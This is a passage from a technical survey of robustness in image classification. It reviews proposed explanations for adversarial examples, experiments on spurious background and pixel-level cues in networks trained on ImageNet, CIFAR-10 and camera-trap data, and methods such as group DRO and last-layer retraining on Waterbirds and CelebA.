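On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. When n is large, nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the points wrong, the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. The edge of that cap is about z/√n from the equator, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ of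 a bell curve lies. At least half of all points are then within that distance of an error, and any other arrangement of the errors brings the points closer to them.

For a classifier that gets one point in 1,000 wrong in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture), this distance is 3.09 ÷ 55.4, or 0.056. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to 0.086, so the attacker's change is only about one and a half times as large.

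This task has no fragile feature at these distances. Only a point's distance from the centre predicts the label, and an attacker has to change that distance by 0.15 to reach the midpoint between the spheres. The vulnerability comes entirely from the classifier's remaining errors. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for a sphere that holds several classes. If a class takes up enough of the sphere, nearly every point in the class lies close to its boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

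Photographs, however, don't spread evenly over a sphere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere in which a classifier becomes quite robust once each class occupies only a small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. People also recognise attacked pictures correctly, so it is possible to classify them robustly. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, which would be impossible if there were a universal geometric barrier to robustness.

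Even on the spheres, the difficulty lies in learning. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest number of examples and makes almost no errors, even under attack. The paper also reports that standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on this task when there are many dimensions.

Fragile features and geometry can both contribute, since geometry determines how close the errors are to an image but not what they consist of. If the errors were scattered at random, a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples should learn nothing about the real classes, as happened with Nakkiran's specially constructed attacks. Networks trained on examples from standard attacks did learn about the real classes, so randomly scattered errors can't explain all adversarial examples.

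In a related account, as Ilyas and colleagues summarise it, Nic Ford and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that robustness to attacks goes with robustness to suitably scaled random noise. If the boundary between two classes is flat near a CIFAR-10 picture, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes an error only 1% of the time, then the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the picture. An adversarial example therefore exists much closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy, which is about 5.5 away.

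Adversarial training also made networks more accurate under noise in experiments by Yin and colleagues, which fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues object that the account doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise. Fragile features could be the reason, because noise disturbs them more than robust ones.

### Too few training pictures

A network might also be vulnerable because its training set is large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proposed this explanation. According to Ilyas and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in its model, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension.

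A made-up example with two classes of pictures illustrates the difference. Each picture consists of 10,000 numbers drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 5. In one class, each number averages +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern, and in the other class all the signs are reversed. A simple classifier stores one labelled picture as a template. It multiplies each number in a new picture by the matching number in the template, adds up the products, and assigns the template's label if the total is positive.

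For a new picture of the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the template is mostly noise, and its numbers have an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who shifts every number in the new picture by 0.5 can lower the total by about 20,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong. If the learner uses the average of 100 pictures as its template, most of the noise cancels and the average size falls to about 1.0. The same attack lowers the total by only about 5,000, and the learner still gets almost every picture right.

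If a network is vulnerable only because it had too little data, the true pattern is robust but the network has estimated it badly, and ordinary training on more pictures fixes the problem. If the data contain fragile patterns that predict the label, ordinary training should leave a network vulnerable however many pictures it sees, because using those patterns improves accuracy. GoogLeNet learned from more than a million ImageNet pictures, yet Goodfellow and colleagues changed its answer by altering pixel values by about one brightness step. This is evidence against a simple shortage of data, though a million pictures may still be too few.

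The relabelled pictures are stronger evidence. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in Schmidt's model an altered picture can't replace a picture of the target class unless the change is so large that no robust classifier exists. Altered pictures did replace them in their experiment. They still don't reject Schmidt's conclusion. A network that ignores fragile patterns gets less information from each picture, so it should need more pictures. Consistent with this, their network trained on rebuilt pictures was more robust on those pictures than on new ones rebuilt in the same way.

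### Solutions that the training algorithm prefers

Several classifiers can fit the same data equally well, and training may settle on a vulnerable one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that this happens in a simple setting, where the data form k clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another and equally far from zero. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, so its centre acts as a feature that signals that class.

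With five clusters in each class, a robust network would have separate units that each detect one cluster and do not respond to faint traces of the others. Gradient descent instead gives every unit a mixture of all the features of its class. The network in effect adds up the evidence for each class's five features and compares the two totals.

Suppose a picture shows one feature of the first class at full strength, so the totals are 1 and 0. An attacker subtracts a tenth of each of that class's five features and adds a tenth of each of the other class's five. Both totals become 0.5, and a slightly larger change reverses the answer. Because the ten changes are at right angles, their combined length is √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 of the length of one feature. Reaching the midpoint between two clusters of different classes would take a change of 0.71. The gap widens with more clusters. The learned network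 resists changes up to a length of roughly √(d/k), where d is the number of dimensions, but there is a network that resists changes of roughly √d.

The proof covers two-layer networks with small starting weights, and it requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters that is ten billion dimensions, up to a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't directly describe real image data. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore tested its prediction that finer labels help a network keep features separate. They trained one ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes and another to distinguish all ten classes, then combined the second network's scores into the same two groups. The network trained on ten classes was more robust. The same was true of a similar network on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even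 digits.

This result complicates the view that vulnerability is a property of the data, because the pictures stayed the same and only the labels changed. The two accounts are still compatible, since in this theory each feature is robust on its own but their average is useful and fragile. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that real networks may likewise merge several meaningful local features into a single fragile one. The results from the relabelled pictures fit both accounts, because an attack on an averaging network also adds faint amounts of the target class's real features.

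A direct test would compare equally accurate networks that are trained on the same pictures but combine features to different degrees. Training with finer labels is only a rough version of this test, because the labels also give the network more information. Finer labels also don't remove the vulnerability, since ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes are still easy to attack. Each class may contain several types of picture that the network still averages together, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the remaining vulnerability.

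### Too many features for the available dimensions

A network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it stores them in directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When a network reads feature j from such a layer, it gets

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between the directions of the two features. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the interference in the second term stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that all the interference pushes the same way.

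Suppose the target feature overlaps with 900 others by 0.1 each. Activating each of them at a strength of 1/90 adds 900 × 0.1 × 1/90 = 1 to the target's reading, as if the target were fully present. If the 900 inputs are independent, the total change has a length of 0.33, compared with 1 if the target were activated directly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed more features into each dimension, but does not speculate about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that this packing is the main cause. They trained models to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied the packing by changing how rarely the features occurred, and vulnerability rose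 with packing, except for a dip when features shared a dimension in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately, which suggests less packing. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, but an autoencoder trained on normal pictures may activate many features for any unfamiliar input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change the packing in a real network directly, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

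Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task where they could calculate the true label of every altered input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. When a linear network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, its representations of the classes overlapped and attacks succeeded. The attack directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered its answer also altered the right answer.

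The experiment also offers another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When input features occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. On both this account and that of Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses. But according to Stevinson and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

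They then trained vision transformers on photographs, giving each model a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they measured how the scores changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps in the output layer.

| Width of the narrow layer ÷ number of classes | CIFAR-10: correlation with prediction | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: correlation with prediction | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
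|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The predictions work well when the layer is very narrow, but explain little about CIFAR-10 attacks once the layer has one dimension per class. Networks without a narrow layer can still compress their features. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions a CIFAR-10 transformer's activity needed fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

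### Comparing the accounts on the same attacks

Few experiments test these accounts against one another. The score devised by Crawford and colleagues comes closest to doing so. Their results suggest that chance differences between training runs can explain many of the smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network but almost none of the larger ones, which exploit weaknesses that similar networks share.

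The score doesn't show that the shared weaknesses come from fragile patterns in the data, because the networks in each comparison differ only in their random starting weights. A weakness caused by too small a training set would appear in all of them and count as shared. The same is true of a weakness caused by a way of averaging or packing features that the data favour.

Attacks also transfer between networks trained on different subsets of the data, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so accidents of a single training sample can't be the whole explanation. Feature averaging and superposition are harder to rule out, because the structure of the data shapes both.

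Varying a network's width while keeping its training pictures the same would help to show whether superposition or fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability. If superposition is the cause, a network with enough room to keep its features separate should resist attacks, as the linear network did in the artificial task. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had to separate only ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its last hidden layer was far wider than ten, yet it misclassified every attacked picture. Crowding among the classes at the output is therefore an unlikely cause, though earlier layers may pack in many more features than there are classes.

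## Experiments that change the background or plant a false cue

Adversarial examples reveal little about why a network misclassifies unaltered photographs. To find out, researchers can break the link between one visible cue and the label, leave the object unchanged, and count the additional errors. Most have started with the background.

### Familiar animals in new places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. All the pictures from one camera share nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses what to frame. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten of the locations. They then tested it on pictures taken at those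 ten locations on other days and on pictures from nine other locations. Each location has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the location can narrow down the animal.

| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the rise in error by about half. This suggests that backgrounds cause a good part of the rise, but cropping also enlarges small animals, and the network no longer has to locate them. In relative terms cropping doesn't help, since error more than doubles with or without it.

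The cause of the remaining 11.4 points is also hard to identify. A crop still contains some background, and a new location brings new lighting and sometimes a different type of camera, such as one with an infrared flash. Beery and colleagues' examples of failures on crops include a bobcat labelled as a cat and a bobcat in an unusual pose labelled as a raccoon, and neither looks like a background error. More training pictures from the same ten locations helped little. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

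### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the background and kept the object. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set the new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a random class. They then measured

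background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds.

The same-class set serves as a control because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can themselves cause errors. Both sets have these flaws, so their effects largely cancel in the subtraction.

The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. These figures slightly understate the effect of a wrong background, because the randomly chosen background comes from the correct class about one time in nine. It is still unclear why ImageNet training helps. Splitting the nine classes into finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it.

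The five ImageNet-trained networks got 91% to 97% of the unaltered pictures right, but only 70% to 85% of the pictures with same-class backgrounds. Pasting alone therefore lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points, which for every network was more than the further drop from mismatched backgrounds. Without the same-class control set, backgrounds would have seemed to account for the whole drop of 19 to 35 points between unaltered pictures and those with random backgrounds. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds makes up only 30% to 43% of that drop. Some of the loss from pasting may still be due to backgrounds, because the scene behind one fish may not suit another.

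Two other figures from this study should be read with the same care. Xiao and colleagues report that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. They count a picture in this group if the network gets the original right and the random-background version wrong, so the figure includes errors that the pasting caused. They also report that for 87.5% of objects, some background makes the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background for each object. Even the most effective insect background fooled the network on only about half of the non-insect objects.

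Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed scored 40% to 50% on ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. The more accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying pictures from the background alone, but their background gap was smaller because they had improved even more at recognising the object.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which is roughly how unrelated the background is to the object. The control images show each object alone on black, white or random noise.

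### Why ObjectNet cannot isolate backgrounds

ObjectNet, the best-known test with unusual backgrounds, produced a much larger drop of about 40 to 45 points, but its pictures also have unusual rotations and viewpoints. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that only 113 of its 313 object classes match ImageNet classes, so an ImageNet network can be scored on 18,574 of the 50,000 pictures.

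To separate the three factors, someone would have to photograph the same objects in all eight combinations of usual and unusual background, rotation and viewpoint. The difference in accuracy between two sets that differ only in background would then be the effect of the background.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ObjectNet's objects are also new, that other items sometimes hide part of them, and that its scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original tests for running the networks on whole scenes when they could have cropped each picture to the labelled object. If a photograph of a teapot also shows a chair, a network that answers "chair" is marked wrong, although it has correctly recognised an object in the picture.

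### Adding noise to one region

Swapped backgrounds miss spurious cues in the foreground, such as the fingers that hold a band aid. Singla and Feizi, whose workers had judged which of a network's internal features were spurious, could test both kinds. For each feature of a class, they took the 65 training pictures in which it responded most strongly and used its heatmap as a mask. They then computed

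noisy picture = x + 0.25 × (z × m),

where x is the picture, z is random noise and m is the mask, which is close to 1 where the feature responds and close to 0 elsewhere. People can still see what the picture shows. If accuracy falls when the noise covers a spurious region, the network was using that region.

Adding noise to the fingers lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "band aid" by 41.5 points. Noise on food lowered its accuracy on "plate" by 32.3 points, and noise on flowers lowered its accuracy on "butterfly" by 21.5. The network normally recognises "drake", a male duck, 95.4% of the time. Noise on either of two spurious regions, one of them the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6.

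Workers found at least one spurious feature in 93 of the 232 classes. In 34 of these, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most important spurious feature with the least important core feature. Averaged over classes, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core regions did.

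*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to all of ImageNet and found a spurious feature in 357 of the 1,000 classes. In 15 classes, the five most important features were all spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. One that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley".

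These numbers show how common spurious cues are, but they can't be used to calculate the share of errors those cues cause. Each test used the 65 pictures, out of roughly 1,300 per class, in which the cue was strongest, so accuracy on a typical picture of a drake will depend less on the water. Removing the cue can also remove legitimate evidence. Singla and colleagues mention that a flame may be so bright that it hides the matchstick, which makes the flame the best evidence of a match.

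### Photographs of the cue without the object

Noise and cut-outs both produce unrealistic images. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided this by looking for real photographs that contain a cue but not the object, such as one of a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make a network predict the class.

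To find such features, they analysed how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 varies among the training pictures of a single class. In the class "hummingbird", for example, one direction separated pictures with a feeder from the rest. For each class, a person looked at the ten most promising directions and marked those that showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the marks, 322 harmful features remained in 230 of the 1,000 classes. This is fewer than in the survey by Singla and colleagues, partly because the criterion is stricter.

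The team then searched nine million photographs for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Several networks labelled graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala" and a jet of water as "fireboat". Some of these pictures showed another ImageNet class, but the networks still followed the cue. For example, they labelled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird". The water jet also caused errors on ordinary test pictures of fountains, because jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training data. A cue can have this effect even when it is missing from most of a class's training pictures. The feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

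For the final test set, the team collected 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 features. They scored networks by how often a photo of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a cue-only photo. A network that does not rely on the cue should score close to 1. A network with a score of 0.80 for hummingbirds gives a photo of only the bird feeder a higher hummingbird probability than a photo of a hummingbird in one comparison out of five.

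Networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.63 and 0.88. Those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes scored between 0.89 and 0.92, partly because cues such as bird feeders have their own classes there. The team concludes that harmful features come mainly from the training set rather than from a particular network. Similarly, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that, across 89 models, the classes that suffered most from a missing cue in one model tended to suffer most in others, with an average correlation of 0.69.

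The scores do not measure lost accuracy. The test set is limited to photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified, not a random sample, so it makes the problem look more common than it is. The study does show that a cue can cause an error on an unedited photograph.

### Whether CLIP models take the same cues

The evidence is mixed on whether CLIP depends less on spurious cues because it learned from 400 million captioned pictures. A training set that large might show most objects in most settings. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports that adding noise to one background feature lowered accuracy on its chosen pictures of loggerheads, a kind of sea turtle, as follows.

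| Network | Accuracy without noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 73.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 53.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 35.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 30.8 |

In a comparison of 42 models, Singla and colleagues found CLIP "highly susceptible" to spurious features when used zero-shot, meaning that it matches images to class names without further training. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs and found that it correctly classified only about 42% of the spiders on beaches, which is worse than chance. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land in Waterbirds, a standard test that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds.

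By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing images of a class from images containing only a spurious cue. CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained written words. In the test by Neuhaus and colleagues, CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.88 to 0.92, about the same as networks pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

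The studies disagree partly because they use CLIP differently, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet can teach it ImageNet's cues. The choice of pictures also matters, because a test set of pictures that ImageNet classifiers get wrong can easily miss cues that CLIP learned from captions.

### Why networks learn the false cue

In most training pictures the object is in plain view, so a network could ignore the background. In the turtle example, the network relied on the setting because the shell was sometimes unreadable. But networks can also learn the false cue when the object alone would always give the right answer.

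One explanation is simplicity bias, a preference for features that are easy to compute. Harshay Shah and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), they found that networks rely more on a simple spurious feature than on a more informative one that is harder to learn. For example, a network can detect green at the bottom of a picture with very little computation, but it needs several layers to detect the outline of a cow.

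Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Anders Andreassen and Behnam Neyshabur showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) that even linear classifiers can rely on spurious features in easy tasks. They traced this to two kinds of skew in the data, one geometric and one statistical.

A made-up example shows how the geometric skew works. Suppose there are 100 training pictures with labels +1 and −1. The shape feature always equals the label. The background feature equals 3 times the label in 95 pictures and −3 times the label in the other five. Each picture also has incidental details found in no other picture, with a strength of 10. A classifier scores each picture with a weighted sum of its features, and every training picture must score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Several classifiers can do this, and training tends to favour the one whose squared weights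 have the smallest sum.

- A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1.
- A classifier that uses the background needs a weight of 1/3. This gives the 95 usual pictures a score of 1 and the five exceptions a score of −1. To raise each exception to 1, the classifier memorises its details with a weight of 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.11 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.31.

The second classifier fits the training data equally well with smaller weights, so training selects it over the first. It misclassifies a new picture with an unusual background because the details it memorised don't occur there. The best mixture of shape, background and memorised details has a sum of 0.21 and makes the same mistake. Exceptions make the shortcut less likely to be learned only if there are enough of them. With 23 or more, the shape classifier would have smaller weights than the one that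 memorises exceptions.

The statistical skew concerns the speed of learning. Without the incidental details, the classifier with the smallest weights for the same pictures uses only shape. Training starts with all weights at zero, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 50%. In the first step, the shape weight grows by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 times the step size. The background weight grows by 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 times the step size, because the background is a stronger signal and usually matches the label. The classifier now mislabels the five exceptions. Later, the usual pictures have small errors and change the weights little, while the errors on the exceptions reduce the background weight. With only five exceptions, this correction is slow, so a classifier that stops training early still relies on the background.

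### Planting a false cue

Researchers can test this kind of account by adding a cue themselves, because they then know exactly how strong it is. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of every CIFAR-10 picture. The digits are random in the clean version of the training set, while in the skewed version most pictures carry the digit that stands for their class. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on pictures with random digits. The table gives the networks' error rates.

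| Training digits | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.2–3.4% | 4.1–4.3% | 6.9–7.2% | 1.8–1.9% |
| Faint, match the class in 15 of 16 pictures | 5.2% | 7.2% | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| Strong, match in 15 of 16 | 8.6% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 5.1% |
| Faint, match in 127 of 128 | 7.8% | 11.3% | 29.2% | 5.4% |
| Strong, match in 127 of 128 | 17.5% | 25.3% | 52.4% | 11.6% |

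The only difference between the training sets is whether the digit predicts the class, so the digit must have caused the extra errors. The number of extra errors grows as the cue becomes more visible and exceptions become rarer, as expected from the two skews. It also varies about fivefold between networks trained on the same pictures.

Tsoy and Konstantinov mainly wanted to find where in a network the shortcut forms. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks side by side, so that some blocks learned from clean pictures while the others learned from skewed ones. They then compared the errors. No single block was responsible. The earlier and middle blocks mostly learned the false cue, while the last blocks mostly stopped using the true one.

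For ResNet-18 with the strong, common digit, training only the final layer on clean pictures removed about three quarters of the extra error, even though all the earlier layers had been trained on the skewed pictures. The network therefore still contained most of the information about the object. Hermann and colleagues likewise found unused shape information in texture-biased networks.

### Cues that people cannot see

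A planted cue can be invisible. Stojnić and colleagues studied the traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels, such as the effects of JPEG compression. In ImageNet, the compression settings are slightly associated with the class, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The figure is 0.067 in the larger version of ImageNet. In captioned web pictures, the content is more strongly associated with the camera settings. Football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

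To test whether such links matter, the team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and recompressed the training pictures. A chosen percentage of the pictures in each class got that class's setting, and the rest got a random one. The higher the percentage, the more the networks' predictions depended on compression. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing, which the team had not linked to the classes, so they seem to have learned to notice low-level traces in general.

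Accuracy on the original test images fell clearly when the planted link was strong but not noticeably when it was weak. The natural link in ImageNet is weaker than any of the planted ones, so compression traces are unlikely to cause large losses there.

The team also trained a ResNet-50 with extra colour changes, blur and greyscale pictures, which made it less sensitive to these traces. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on ImageNet-C, 3.2 on ImageNet-R and 3.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. But those alterations do more than hide camera traces, so the gains may have little to do with cameras. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, colour distortion alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.7 points.

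### How large the effect is

The controlled experiments leave little doubt that spurious cues cause errors. The background gap is the best available figure for comparing this effect with the losses on shifted test sets. ImageNet-trained networks lost 6 to 14 points of accuracy when every background came from a random class. Networks lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, and ResNet-50 lost 56 points on ImageNet-R. If mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy as much on ObjectNet as on the nine broad classes, they would explain about 13% to 35% of the ObjectNet drop.

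This comparison is rough and could be off in either direction. ObjectNet's pictures come from people's homes, which are plausible places for a kettle or a chair, so its backgrounds may mislead less than random ones. But its objects also appear at odd angles, and a network that can't make out the object may rely more on the background. The nine broad classes are also much easier to tell apart than the 113 kinds of object.

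The gap covers only backgrounds. Other spurious cues, including the foreground objects in Salient ImageNet, would add to it, but nobody has measured how much they reduce accuracy on pictures chosen without regard to the cue. ImageNet-V2 is a different problem for the spurious-feature explanation, because accuracy fell even though its backgrounds should suit its objects about as well as ImageNet's do.

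## What happens to robustness when a spurious feature is removed

Swapping backgrounds shows how much accuracy a network loses when a spurious cue misleads it. Researchers can also stop the network from using the cue and see which failures disappear. If spurious features cause most brittleness, removing the important ones should raise accuracy on many kinds of unfamiliar images.

### Removing the background cue in Waterbirds

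Most work on removing spurious features uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images.

| | Land background | Water background |
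|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy across these four groups. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training pictures, so it estimates in-distribution accuracy. A network that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise

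the largest value, over the four groups g, of the average loss in group g.

Their algorithm, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives more weight to pictures from whichever group currently has a high loss. It has trouble with large networks such as ResNet-50, which can memorise every training picture. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so there is no worst group to favour. The researchers therefore made memorising harder, either by strongly penalising large network weights or by stopping training early.

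| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The two restrictions help group DRO but hurt ordinary training. A network that can't memorise everything lowers its average loss most by predicting from the background, even though it gets the few exceptions wrong.

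### Reweighting features that the network already has

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe a method that takes less computation. They first tested ordinary Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. One network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. For another network, trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, the grey background raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight.

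The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of features for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so giving it weight does little to improve the new layer's predictions. They ran the same test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The spurious cue is gender, since blond men make up only 1% of the training pictures.

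| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both because the models lost a useful cue.

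*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), shows that group DRO also works mainly by changing the last layer. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six datasets, none of the specialised training methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this step.

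Pretraining on ImageNet helped these networks. Kirichenko and colleagues list a result of 89.1% for ordinary training on a subset of Waterbirds with groups of equal size. Such a subset can contain at most 224 images, far too few to learn what a waterbird looks like from scratch.

Retraining the last layer can also fail when the earlier layers haven't kept the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could recover the vehicle well from the network's features when the digit matched it in 95% or 99% of pictures, but not when the digit always matched. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers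 improves worst-group accuracy.

### Whether the gains carry over to other shifts

The Waterbirds dataset has one dominant spurious feature by design, and removing it fixes most of the errors in the worst-performing group. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether the same method helps with other kinds of unfamiliar images.

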